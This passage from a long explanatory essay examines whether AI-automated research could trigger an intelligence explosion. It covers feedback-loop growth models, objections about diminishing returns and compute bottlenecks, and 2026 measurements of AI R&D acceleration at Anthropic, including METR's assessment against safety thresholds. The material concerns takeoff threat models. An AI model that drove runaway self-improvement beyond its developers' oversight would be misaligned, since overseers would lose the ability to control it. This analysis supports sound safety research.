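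The mathematics doesn't determine how short each round of improvement could get. Ord lists loops that take decades, such as developing a successor to the most advanced chip-printing method; months, such as improving a model's main training run; and seconds, such as rewriting the software tools around a model. The quickest loops improve only a small part of the system. A model that keeps rewriting its tools but stays the same itself will probably run out of useful changes. The larger gains come from the slower loops, each of which seems to have a minimum length.

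He sketches the course of an explosion on this basis. Progress is exponential while people do the research. As AI takes over, the rounds get shorter and growth is faster than exponential. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, until capability approaches some limit and levels off. The equations for singular growth might describe the second stage well and still be wrong about everything after it. The process could still be dangerous without singular growth. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, a decade of progress would happen every year.

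### Loops with several links

In the fixed-hardware model, doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. A real loop has more steps, and a gain can shrink at each one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out the conditions under which such a loop would produce "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up even though nobody adds researchers or computing power from outside.

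The paper measures each link by its elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. Better algorithms affect further progress in two ways. They directly change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they make AI systems more capable, so the systems contribute more to research. The strength of this second route, which the paper calls the core feedback loop, is the product of the elasticities along it. Progress accelerates if the strengths of the two routes add up to more than 1, meaning that a 1% rise in the efficiency of algorithms raises the amount of new improvement per year by more than 1%. If they add up to exactly 1, efficiency grows at a constant percentage rate.

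Rearranged, the condition says that three numbers must multiply to more than 1:

1. the return to research, which is r in the model above;
2. the percentage rise in total research effort when AI systems become 1% more capable;
3. the percentage rise in capability when algorithms become 1% more efficient.

The fixed-hardware model assumes that a 1% gain in algorithms raises research effort by exactly 1%. If AI contributes only part of the research, the increase may be much smaller. If it is 0.5%, for example, r has to exceed 2 rather than the usual 1, so an r of 1.5 is not enough. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough calculation and find that the loop is currently too weak to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

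Yudkowsky's essay *Sustained Strong Recursion* describes a loop with a weak link of this kind. He imagines giving engineers at the chip-maker Intel computers from many years in the future, sealed so that they could not copy the designs. He did not expect chips to improve ten times as fast as a result, because the engineers would have better tools but the same brains, and much of the work would still depend on how fast they could think. Yudkowsky thinks AI would be different because the engineers would themselves be programs running on the improved computers.

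Full automation of AI research would strengthen the second link, but growth can still slow down if r is well below 1. Cunningham and colleagues make this point against Good, who inferred an intelligence explosion directly from machines' ability to design machines.

The condition can also hold for a while and then fail. Suppose that two processes each use half the computation needed to run an AI system, and that AI is good at improving only one of them. Progress on that process may accelerate dramatically, but even if it ends up needing no computation at all, the total falls only by half. The paper calls such episodes "growth spurts" and predicts that they are likely, because AI helps most with problems where it is easy to check whether a solution works.

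Other loops run through the economy. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for computers and data, and these make AI more capable. The core feedback loop then does not have to exceed the threshold alone. If it had a strength of 0.7 and the economic loops added 0.4, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate. The economic loops can run through a single company's revenue, so they do not need a boom in the whole economy. But they are slower, because data centres and chip factories take time to build, and a shortage of computing power could hold back the core loop in the meantime.

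Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar threshold by a different route. He borrows the idea of a reproduction number from the study of epidemics, where it means the average number of people whom one patient infects. His version applies to a small gain in AI capability and tells whether the gain produces a larger or smaller one in the next round:

R = χa/σ

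Here a is the increase in research productivity that a gain in capability could bring. The factor χ, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of that increase that reaches the next system after testing, training and deployment. It can be high even when people are involved, provided that they check and adopt good ideas quickly. The last term, σ, is the rate at which further progress gets harder. Gains grow from round to round if R is above 1 and shrink if it is below. In the fixed-hardware model, with capability measured as the logarithm of software efficiency, χa is λ and σ is β, so R is the same as r.

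Burtsev's model adds the delay between an improvement and its return as better research. Hiring more people or buying more computers speeds up progress, but in the simplest version it does not change R, because it speeds up the benefits of each gain and the exhaustion of easy ideas by the same factor. The delay also limits how fast a gain can grow, however many people or computers are added. With an R of 2 and a delay of six months, a small lead in capability can at best double every six months. With an R of 1.1, doubling takes at least 3.6 years. A runaway loop with R just above 1 therefore looks like ordinary progress, and a well-funded field can advance quickly even with R below 1.

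Burtsev ran his model with different values of a to show how much depends on the strength of the feedback. He placed human-level AI and superintelligence at two arbitrary points on his scale and set the pace so that getting from one to the other would take 72 years without feedback. Weak feedback, with R below 1 throughout, cut this to 53 years. Moderate feedback, which pushed R just above 1 for a time, cut it to 12 years, and the strongest feedback he tried cut it to less than six months. He had no measurements to base the values on and chose them to span a range of outcomes, so the results are not a forecast. But they show that the same model can produce what Bostrom calls a slow takeoff or a moderate one, which lasts months or years, depending on the strength of the feedback, which nobody has measured directly.

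The loop can also span several organizations. Suppose three laboratories each have an R of 0.6 from their own work and another 0.3 from the advances of each of the other two. No laboratory could sustain acceleration alone, but the group has an R of 1.2. A company could therefore find that its own R is safely below the threshold while belonging to a group whose R is above it.

### What the equations leave out

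A thousandfold rise in software efficiency, S, means that the same computers can run a thousand times as many researchers, without making any of them more intelligent. Ord calls this a labour explosion. He treats it as a lower limit on what AI could achieve, since the researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, but he says that nobody has properly modelled that part. Those gains in intelligence may not follow automatically. Much recent progress has come from training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, and he suggests that performance may level off where no such check exists, however much efficient computing is available. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter in the rest of the economy, and the narrow abilities could accelerate without the broad ones.

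Even a real singularity in a measure might be harmless. For example, one measure of a machine's reliability is the average time it runs between failures. If a machine gets steadily more reliable and at some date stops failing altogether, this measure goes to infinity on that date, but the share of tasks the machine gets right only rises to 100%. The machine may still be unable to do anything outside its usual tasks.

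Measurements over a limited period cannot establish whether growth is singular, because that depends on the process's entire future. Growth that looks too slow today can speed up later, and generation time can reach a minimum even when growth looks explosive. Evidence that r is above 1 supports a runaway loop only over the range where r has been measured.

The model's largest omission is the level at which growth stops. Under the formula k·S^(λ−β), diminishing returns alone never halt growth, so anyone who believes in a ceiling has to add it as a separate term. Burtsev does so by making progress infinitely hard as capability approaches a fixed frontier. R then falls below 1 before the system reaches the frontier, however strong the initial feedback. A new scientific idea might move the frontier outwards and start another episode of rapid growth, but Burtsev assumes the frontier's position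 rather than deriving it from the model.

Two AI projects could both have a λ − β of 0.2 and a first doubling of 12 months, but one could improve its software at most eightfold and the other a millionfold. Their records might look almost the same for the first two years. The first would reach its limit after about 32 months and the second after about 87. A third project with the same first doubling, a λ − β of −0.2 and no limit would slow down from the start, but it would still achieve an eightfold improvement in about three and a half years and a millionfold improvement in about a century.

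## What could stop the feedback loop?

Critics give several reasons to expect the feedback loop to fail, but some of these might only limit or slow it. If the difficulty of AI research grows faster than AI can add researchers, progress never speeds up on its own. If the constraint is a shortage of computers or the time needed to build factories, progress may still speed up a great deal before leveling off, or speed up over decades.

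### Ideas get harder to find

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared the progress of various industries, products and firms with the amount of research behind it. In every case, research effort was rising while research productivity, the progress per researcher, was falling sharply. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Maintaining that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), a news report on an earlier version of the paper, gives the fall in productivity as about 6.8% a year, which halves it every ten years. The research blog Nintil mentions a follow-up study that found ideas getting harder to find outside the United States too.

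Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, uses the Moore's law figure against the intelligence explosion. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond. The first fish are near the surface and easily fooled, and the ones that remain are deeper and warier. He gives two more examples. American regulators approved over 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. (Part of the fall in drugs has another cause, since regulators began to demand much more evidence that a drug works.)

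Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not help, because the difficulty lies in the problem itself. He grants that AI would have the advantage of holding far more existing knowledge than a person can learn in a career. But even a small loss of productivity in each round of self-improvement becomes a large one after many rounds.

The usual reply is that the workforce compounds as well, and Thorstad's own example shows how much that matters. From 1971 to 2014, the period he gives for the eighteenfold fall, transistor numbers doubled between 21 and 22 times, so each doubling took only about 14% more researchers than the one before. If chips had done the research themselves, and every doubling had also doubled the number of researchers they could run, each doubling would have taken a little over half as long as the last, because the workforce would have doubled while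 the work grew by only 14%. On these figures r, the returns parameter of the previous section, is about 5, and a runaway loop needs only 1.

The calculation has obvious gaps. No chip of that period could do an engineer's job, and chip-makers also spent heavily on equipment, which a count of researchers leaves out. AI software may also have much lower returns than chips did. But even an eighteenfold fall in research productivity does not by itself show that a loop would slow down. Eth and Davidson (2025) make the same point about AI software in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, accepting that returns diminish but arguing from the available evidence that the feedback could overcome this.

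The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank, questions whether the fall should surprise anyone. Its *Must-Read* comment on the research counts 25 doublings in chip density since the early 1970s, an increase of about 32 million times. It argues that there was never a reason to expect a team of fixed size to keep doubling something at a steady rate, so the need for more researchers doesn't mean that anything has gone wrong.

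Thorstad also uses the Moore's law figures against Bostrom, who assumed that recalcitrance, the effort that an improvement takes, falls in inverse proportion to a system's intelligence. Bostrom based this on computer capacity doubling about every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad points out that the effort was far from constant. But an eighteenfold rise in effort is small compared with a rise in transistor numbers of about three million times, and if those numbers measured intelligence, recalcitrance would still have fallen almost as fast as Bostrom assumed. For a system that does all the work of improving itself, the correction would lengthen the time to infinite intelligence by only about a quarter.

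His other correction is more serious. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling rose only linearly while computing power rose exponentially. The software engineer and novelist Ramez Naam similarly argues in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a debate with the futurist George Dvorsky, that exponentially more computing power brings only roughly linear progress on many important problems. For example, if a program has to check every combination of a set of components, each extra component doubles the work, so a computer twice as fast can handle just one more.

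However, a straight line on one scale can be an exponential curve on another. Chess ratings are logarithmic. A player with a 400-point lead should score ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a player with an 800-point lead should score a hundred, so a program whose rating rises steadily is multiplying its odds of winning. This argument is less convincing for weather forecasts, because days of warning aren't measured on a logarithmic scale. Engineers also rarely need the best possible combination, and a good one often takes far less work to find. The feedback loop depends on how much more research a better system gets done, which neither transistor counts nor chess ratings measure.

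If new ideas become harder to find, that prevents acceleration when r is below 1 but only slows it when r is above 1. Even if r starts above 1, it might not stay there. Thorstad gives world population as an example of an accelerating trend that didn't last. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a model published in 1960 projected that it would become infinite in 2026. It is now a little over eight billion, and its growth rate has been falling for decades.

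### Computing power that thought cannot replace

AI developers find out what works largely by running experiments, and experiments need computers. An AI company with a million artificial researchers could still make slow progress if most of them were waiting for computer time.

How much this matters depends on how easily thinking and computing can replace each other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. If it is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a plentiful one can make up for a scarce one. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce one eventually limits progress.

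Suppose that a research project takes a year, with six months of thinking and six months of computing that cannot overlap. With twice as many researchers, and no losses from dividing the work, the thinking takes three months and the project nine, so research goes 1.33 times as fast. With ten times as many, the project takes 6.6 months. With an unlimited number the thinking takes no time at all, but the six months of computing remain, and research is only twice as fast as it was. If K is computing power and L is research labour, both set at 1 today, the pace is

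1 / (½/K + ½/L)

This is the standard economic formula for two inputs with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5. For any elasticity σ below 1, unlimited labour multiplies the pace of research by 2^(σ/(1−σ)). The table shows how many times faster than today research would go if computing power stayed fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | 100 times the labour | A million times the labour | Unlimited labour |
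|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 7.7 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | no ceiling |

The ceiling also depends on how much of the project's time computing takes up. With an elasticity of 0.5, the maximum gain would be tenfold if computing took up a tenth of the time, and about 11% if it took up nine tenths.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, treats compute bottlenecks as one of the strongest objections to an explosion driven by software alone. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, had quantified the objection using an elasticity of 0.7 from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing, which implies a ceiling of five or six times today's pace. Davidson reports that estimates from across the economy give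 ceilings between 2 and about 100 times today's pace.

He thinks that AI research is less constrained than these figures suggest. The studies behind them cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They also count workers without accounting for whether the workers have become cleverer or quicker. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best at their company. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms gradually find ways of working that suit whatever they have plenty of. This might take a factory decades, but fast-thinking AI systems might reorganize their research in days or weeks.

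Davidson also finds the low ceilings themselves hard to believe. An elasticity of 0.5 implies that trillions of superintelligent researchers could at most double the pace of AI software progress. He argues that they could surely speed it up more by designing better experiments, running smaller ones and stopping unpromising ones early. He considers any ceiling below a tenfold increase implausible. This is a judgement, based partly on talking to AI researchers, and a sceptic can reject it.

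Researchers need computing power to run experiments, but he also replies that a fixed stock of computers can run more of them as software improves. If AI software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many experiments on systems of a given ability. The supply of experiments would then grow along with the supply of researchers, so no essential input to research would be fixed.

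A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest current systems are informative, since a method that helps a small model may fail in a large one. Greater efficiency does not allow more of these experiments, because the largest systems grow as well. Davidson replies that researchers may learn to extrapolate from smaller tests. He adds that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing power, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the past decade. If such experiments had been the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed.

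Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily computing power and researchers can substitute for each other, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies used much more of it per employee. When Whitfill and Wu treat computing power itself as the input, they get an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which implies that the two substitute easily. When they use the number of near-frontier experiments instead, calculated as research computing power divided by training computing power, they get −0.10. An elasticity cannot be negative in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

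The two results lead to opposite conclusions. If the elasticity is above 1, unlimited growth requires only that r be above 1, but if the elasticity is below 1, it requires ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, and if it were true, human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Both rest on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. The data on research computing are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu had almost no such data, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant in their data, and they warn that the estimate based on that number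 could be badly wrong.

An elasticity of 1 sets no ceiling, but fixed computing power still weakens the loop, because only the thinking that goes into research grows. If thinking accounts for a third of research, doubling the number of researchers raises research effort by only 26%, and r has to exceed 3. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* applies this correction to rough figures for AI laboratories and finds that it cuts their returns to about a third, below the threshold. The post proposes testing the assumptions directly, for instance by giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they achieve.

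Human labour could be a bottleneck in the same way. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks, some of which only people can do, and leaves out experiments and training. Better technology gets more research out of each computer and shrinks the share of tasks that people must do. By the arithmetic of the year-long project, unlimited AI labour makes research ten times as fast if people do a tenth of the work, and a hundred times as fast if they do a hundredth. So once AI labour is plentiful, automating another human task speeds up research more than running more copies of the AI.

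A bottleneck of this kind limits an explosion but doesn't necessarily prevent one. With an elasticity of 0.5, nothing dramatic happens. With 0.83, near the bottom of the range Davidson considers most likely, AI software could at first advance as much in a year as it would in up to three decades at today's pace. Progress would then slow, because ideas would keep getting harder to find while the pace of research could no longer rise. Davidson rejects the usual form of the bottleneck objection, but he gives only a 10–40% chance that efficiency gains will multiply effective training power (the computing power behind a training run, adjusted for better software) by at least 100,000 within a year without more hardware.

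### Training runs, factories and power stations

If thinking cannot replace computing power, a company can still buy more computers, but it has to wait for manufacturers to build them. A chip factory costs billions of dollars and takes years to build. Thorstad lists other slow steps, such as generating energy, mining materials and making capital equipment. He accepts that AI might speed up all of them, but not that it could make every one thousands of times more efficient overnight, and a single slow step can delay the rest.

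This objection applies to some feedback loops more than to others. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* distinguishes a loop in which AI improves software, one in which it designs better chips, and one in which AI and robots build more chips. The software loop needs no new factories, and the classic scenario relies on it, according to Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill in *Three types of intelligence explosion*. So someone who expects a sudden explosion can accept everything Thorstad writes about mines and power stations, provided software can improve a long way on existing machines.

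If extra research labour can't make up for slow steps such as building computers, those steps limit the pace of research. If unlimited labour only doubled that pace, it would then rise in proportion to the stock of computers. With the stock doubling every year, research would be 64 times as fast as today after five years, before allowing for new ideas getting harder to find. Progress would still speed up, but over years and in public view, since the construction of a few hundred data centres is hard to hide.

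The software loop cannot avoid training, which takes weeks or months for a large model. Ord showed that if each round of improvement takes some minimum time, growth cannot become infinite in finite time. But developers partly choose how long a training run lasts. If software becomes four times as efficient, a developer can train the same model in one month instead of four, or train a more capable model in four months. Companies have mostly chosen the more capable model. A company trying to get through many generations quickly might choose shorter runs, though each generation would then be a smaller improvement.

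The philosopher Magnus Vinding doubts that software could get far ahead of everything else. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, he argues that even a million times as many programmers would soon run short of hardware and energy, and would then have to improve the whole economy, which people and machines are already doing. He notes elsewhere that most engines and power plants already reach 15–40% of the maximum efficiency that physics allows, so their efficiency can double only once or twice more. This limits how much each machine can do with its fuel but not how many machines can be built, although building them is slow.

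### Loops that have not exploded

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, makes two main arguments in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). The first is that science, companies and economies already use their own products to improve themselves, and none has improved at a runaway pace. The second is that intelligence cannot grow on its own, because it depends on a body, an environment and a culture. A brilliant person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read, and children who grow up without human company never fully acquire language. Chollet compares improving a brain without changing its surroundings to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting more goods. He adds that civilization will build AI because no human could do it alone, and that a single AI will be just as unable to build its successor alone.

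Yudkowsky answered in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works. He agrees that a mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but sees no reason it should need decades. Humans and chimpanzees both depend on their environment, yet humans became far more capable. His main example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Within three days it was better than any human player, although people had been building up knowledge of the game for centuries.

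The example refutes the general claim that no single system can outdo what a civilization has learned, but it is less clear that it carries over to AI research. Go has exact rules, so a computer can play millions of games without contact with the outside world and immediately determine the winner of each. An AI researcher has to run experiments that may take weeks. AlphaZero, a later program, became superhuman at Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi with less than 24 hours of practice at each. Vinding points out that it ran on hardware that had taken decades to develop, and that many people had worked for years on its algorithm.

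Yudkowsky also questions how much people gain by thinking together. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who discussed their moves on an online forum with help from four strong players. People share ideas slowly, through speech and writing, and copies of one program might combine their efforts much better. One chess game is weak evidence for Yudkowsky's doubts, and Kasparov himself had learned from generations of earlier players.

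Chollet argues that scientific progress is roughly linear. In his view, physics did not advance more between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950, although science as a whole had grown enormously. In a podcast clip, *François Chollet: Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he agrees that one can accelerate any problem-solving process, but says that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

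Yudkowsky broadly accepts that recent scientific progress has been linear and blames human bureaucracy, which he would not expect to hamper a unified AI. He offers no evidence for that explanation, and the findings of Bloom and colleagues suggest another, that problems get harder however well people organize the work. His objection to Chollet's wider claim that self-improving systems never grow exponentially in practice is stronger, because the world economy has done so for a long time. Yudkowsky and Chollet are also partly measuring different things. Nobody has an agreed unit for discoveries in physics, and the same progress in chips looks exponential when measured by transistor count but linear when measured by the number of doublings.

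Chollet and Yudkowsky disagree most sharply about what has held AI research back. Chollet wrote that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine AI researchers who think 1,000 times as fast but have only ordinary computers to experiment on. He guesses that progress would be about 50 times as fast, because the researchers would choose smaller and quicker experiments. He estimates that giving ordinary researchers computers 1,000 times as fast would speed up progress at most fivefold. His guess of 50 is generous, since even an elasticity of substitution of 1 between research labor and computing, with equal weights, gives only about 32.

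In a 2010 passage quoted by Vinding, Naam gives Intel as an example of a feedback loop that has not exploded. Intel's engineers design chips on computers that contain Intel's chips. Better chips allow more detailed simulations and let software do more of the design work, which leads to better chips. Naam regards such a company, with its thousands of people and machines, as an intelligence that already exceeds any human. Yet Intel grew more slowly as it got larger, and so did Google. He concludes that self-improvement does not always lead to runaway growth, because other forces slow it.

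Yudkowsky's point about Intel's engineers also answers Naam. The engineers' computers became millions of times more powerful, but their brains stayed the same. If AI did the engineering, each round would improve what Muehlhauser and Salamon call "the intelligence that does the improving". Vinding doubts that human engineers were ever the main bottleneck, and nobody has measured how much of Intel's pace depended on them.

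If the engineers held Intel back, that explains why its loop has not exploded, and the history of such loops is poor evidence about one without people in it. But this explanation is also a bottleneck argument, since it attributes the small effect of an enormous increase in computing power to human thought staying the same. In a software explosion, thinking would multiply while the stock of computers stayed the same, so anyone who gives this answer to Naam has to explain why that would be less of an obstacle than a fixed number of human brains.

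## What do measurements show so far?

Data can partly settle whether computing power or human thought holds AI research back, and AI companies have started to collect it. By October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its Claude models about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because AI was helping with the research. This estimate comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. Anthropic gave METR's staff access to internal data that few outsiders had seen.

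### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's news post *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They took no payment, held about fifteen interviews, and examined data on test results, training, headcount and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many standard tests into one score. The scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of about two, but it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

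The result depends on how one analyses the data. Other reasonable choices gave METR figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. The result also depends on when the acceleration supposedly began. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that in April Anthropic had found its index sped up by a factor of 1.86 if the change came with one model, Opus 4.5, and 4.28 if it came with the next, Opus 4.6. The higher figure depended largely on one unusually strong new model.

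METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it but cannot explain why it lasted. METR's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warns that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so real improvement may be smaller, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

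Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a reply from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but argues that publishing what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster.

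### Above or below two

Under its safety policy, Anthropic plans to have stronger security and internal monitoring in place by the time AI doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company estimated that the speed-up was below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

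In September Anthropic still found no sustained twofold acceleration. On November 9 it wrote that Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though it was unsure. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

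These statements conflict less than they seem to, because they refer to different things. They cover different models. In its documents for two of its autumn releases, Anthropic put the acceleration at 1.5 or more and at about 1.7, and METR got 1.9 by adding models that Anthropic had not released, as Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. They also differ in whether they count only the acceleration caused by AI. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8, which is below the threshold of two. The confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the true figure could be above or below two.

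### From single tasks to whole projects

Other figures from Anthropic look much more dramatic. In September it announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes this as work that AI completes by itself with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and no outside group appears to have checked the ratings.

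Claude's share of the work does not measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be larger, since Claude also helps with work it does not lead. It could also be smaller, because once AI labour is cheap, a company may give it minor jobs that nobody would have done otherwise.

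Anthropic also tests how much its models can speed up a program that trains an AI system. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the speedup rose from about 3 times with an earlier model to about 52 times with a later one. AI research requires speeding up code, but this test covers only one program, with a clear score. If such a program took up a tenth of a project's time, running it 52 times as fast would shorten the project by about 10%.

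In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that their best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gives these answers very little weight because people gave them with little thought. Even an accurate estimate would not mean that the company was moving 12 times as fast. In the example of the year-long project, split evenly between thinking and computing, thinking 12 times as fast speeds up the whole project by a factor of only 1.85.

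That is close to METR's estimate, but nobody knows whether an even split is right. In spring 2026, when staff reported a fourfold productivity gain, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly a fortyfold gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and puts the necessary gain at around fivefold, provided that "productivity" means how much faster people are, in effect, working. The same survey answer could therefore imply a small or a large acceleration.

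Better measurements of individual productivity are hard to get. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a staff survey in it provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed. METR has also run experiments that compare how quickly software developers finish tasks with and without AI. According to an update from METR (2026), by early 2026 these experiments were missing many of the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, so the measured speedup was probably too low.

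### Evidence from beyond Anthropic

Epoch AI's index, which tracks the best released models from all developers, has risen steadily since 2024, by about 14 or 15 points a year. Its last clear acceleration was in April 2024, when the best score began rising 90% faster, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. People devised that technique, so capabilities can accelerate without AI systems contributing to the research.

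The steady slope is consistent with METR's finding. Much of Anthropic's acceleration appears only in unreleased models, which Epoch's index leaves out. A company can also improve faster than before by catching up with its rivals, without advancing the frontier. But if AI research were accelerating across the industry, the best released models should eventually improve faster too, and by September 2026 they had not clearly done so.

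Ramez Naam, who used Intel as an example of a loop that has not exploded, examined OpenAI's models in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). He interpreted their results on real tasks from the company's research as flat. This is one critic's interpretation of a company's own data, but other results are consistent with it. Cunningham and colleagues point out that recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimization problem, but often fail at complex debugging. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

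Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a whole project in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original researchers rejected both of the agents' papers. A further run on one of the two projects, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and the judges knew the questions far better than an ordinary reviewer would. An automated system had already produced a paper that passed peer review, but for a conference workshop, where standards can be lower.

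Much of this evidence would make sense if AI agents were better at engineering than at judgement. An agent that can run a hundred experiments overnight saves a researcher a lot of time, but it doesn't help much if it picks the wrong experiments or misreads the results. The gap may be closing. In a test by Anthropic, Claude models from 2025 chose a better next step than human researchers in half of cases, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview did so in 64%. But in November, Epoch tried six newer models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

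### How much progress does research buy?

Whether a speed-up grows by itself depends partly on whether r, the returns parameter, is above 1. The most direct estimates are by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared past progress in three areas of AI research with the number of people publishing in each. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and only the last excludes values below 1, at which the loop would slow down.

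Existing estimates use training efficiency, the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. The size of an AI workforce depends more directly on how much computing power a trained model needs to run, and research may affect that differently. A count of authors is also a rough measure of research effort. The estimate of r will be wrong if the count leaves out a neighbouring field that contributes ideas and is growing at a different rate.

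A more serious problem is that computing power grew rapidly throughout the period. Some of the progress that researchers credit to better ideas may have come from larger computers, or from ideas that work only on larger computers. In that case r would be lower in a software explosion, where the stock of computers hardly changes. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, and counting those would raise r.

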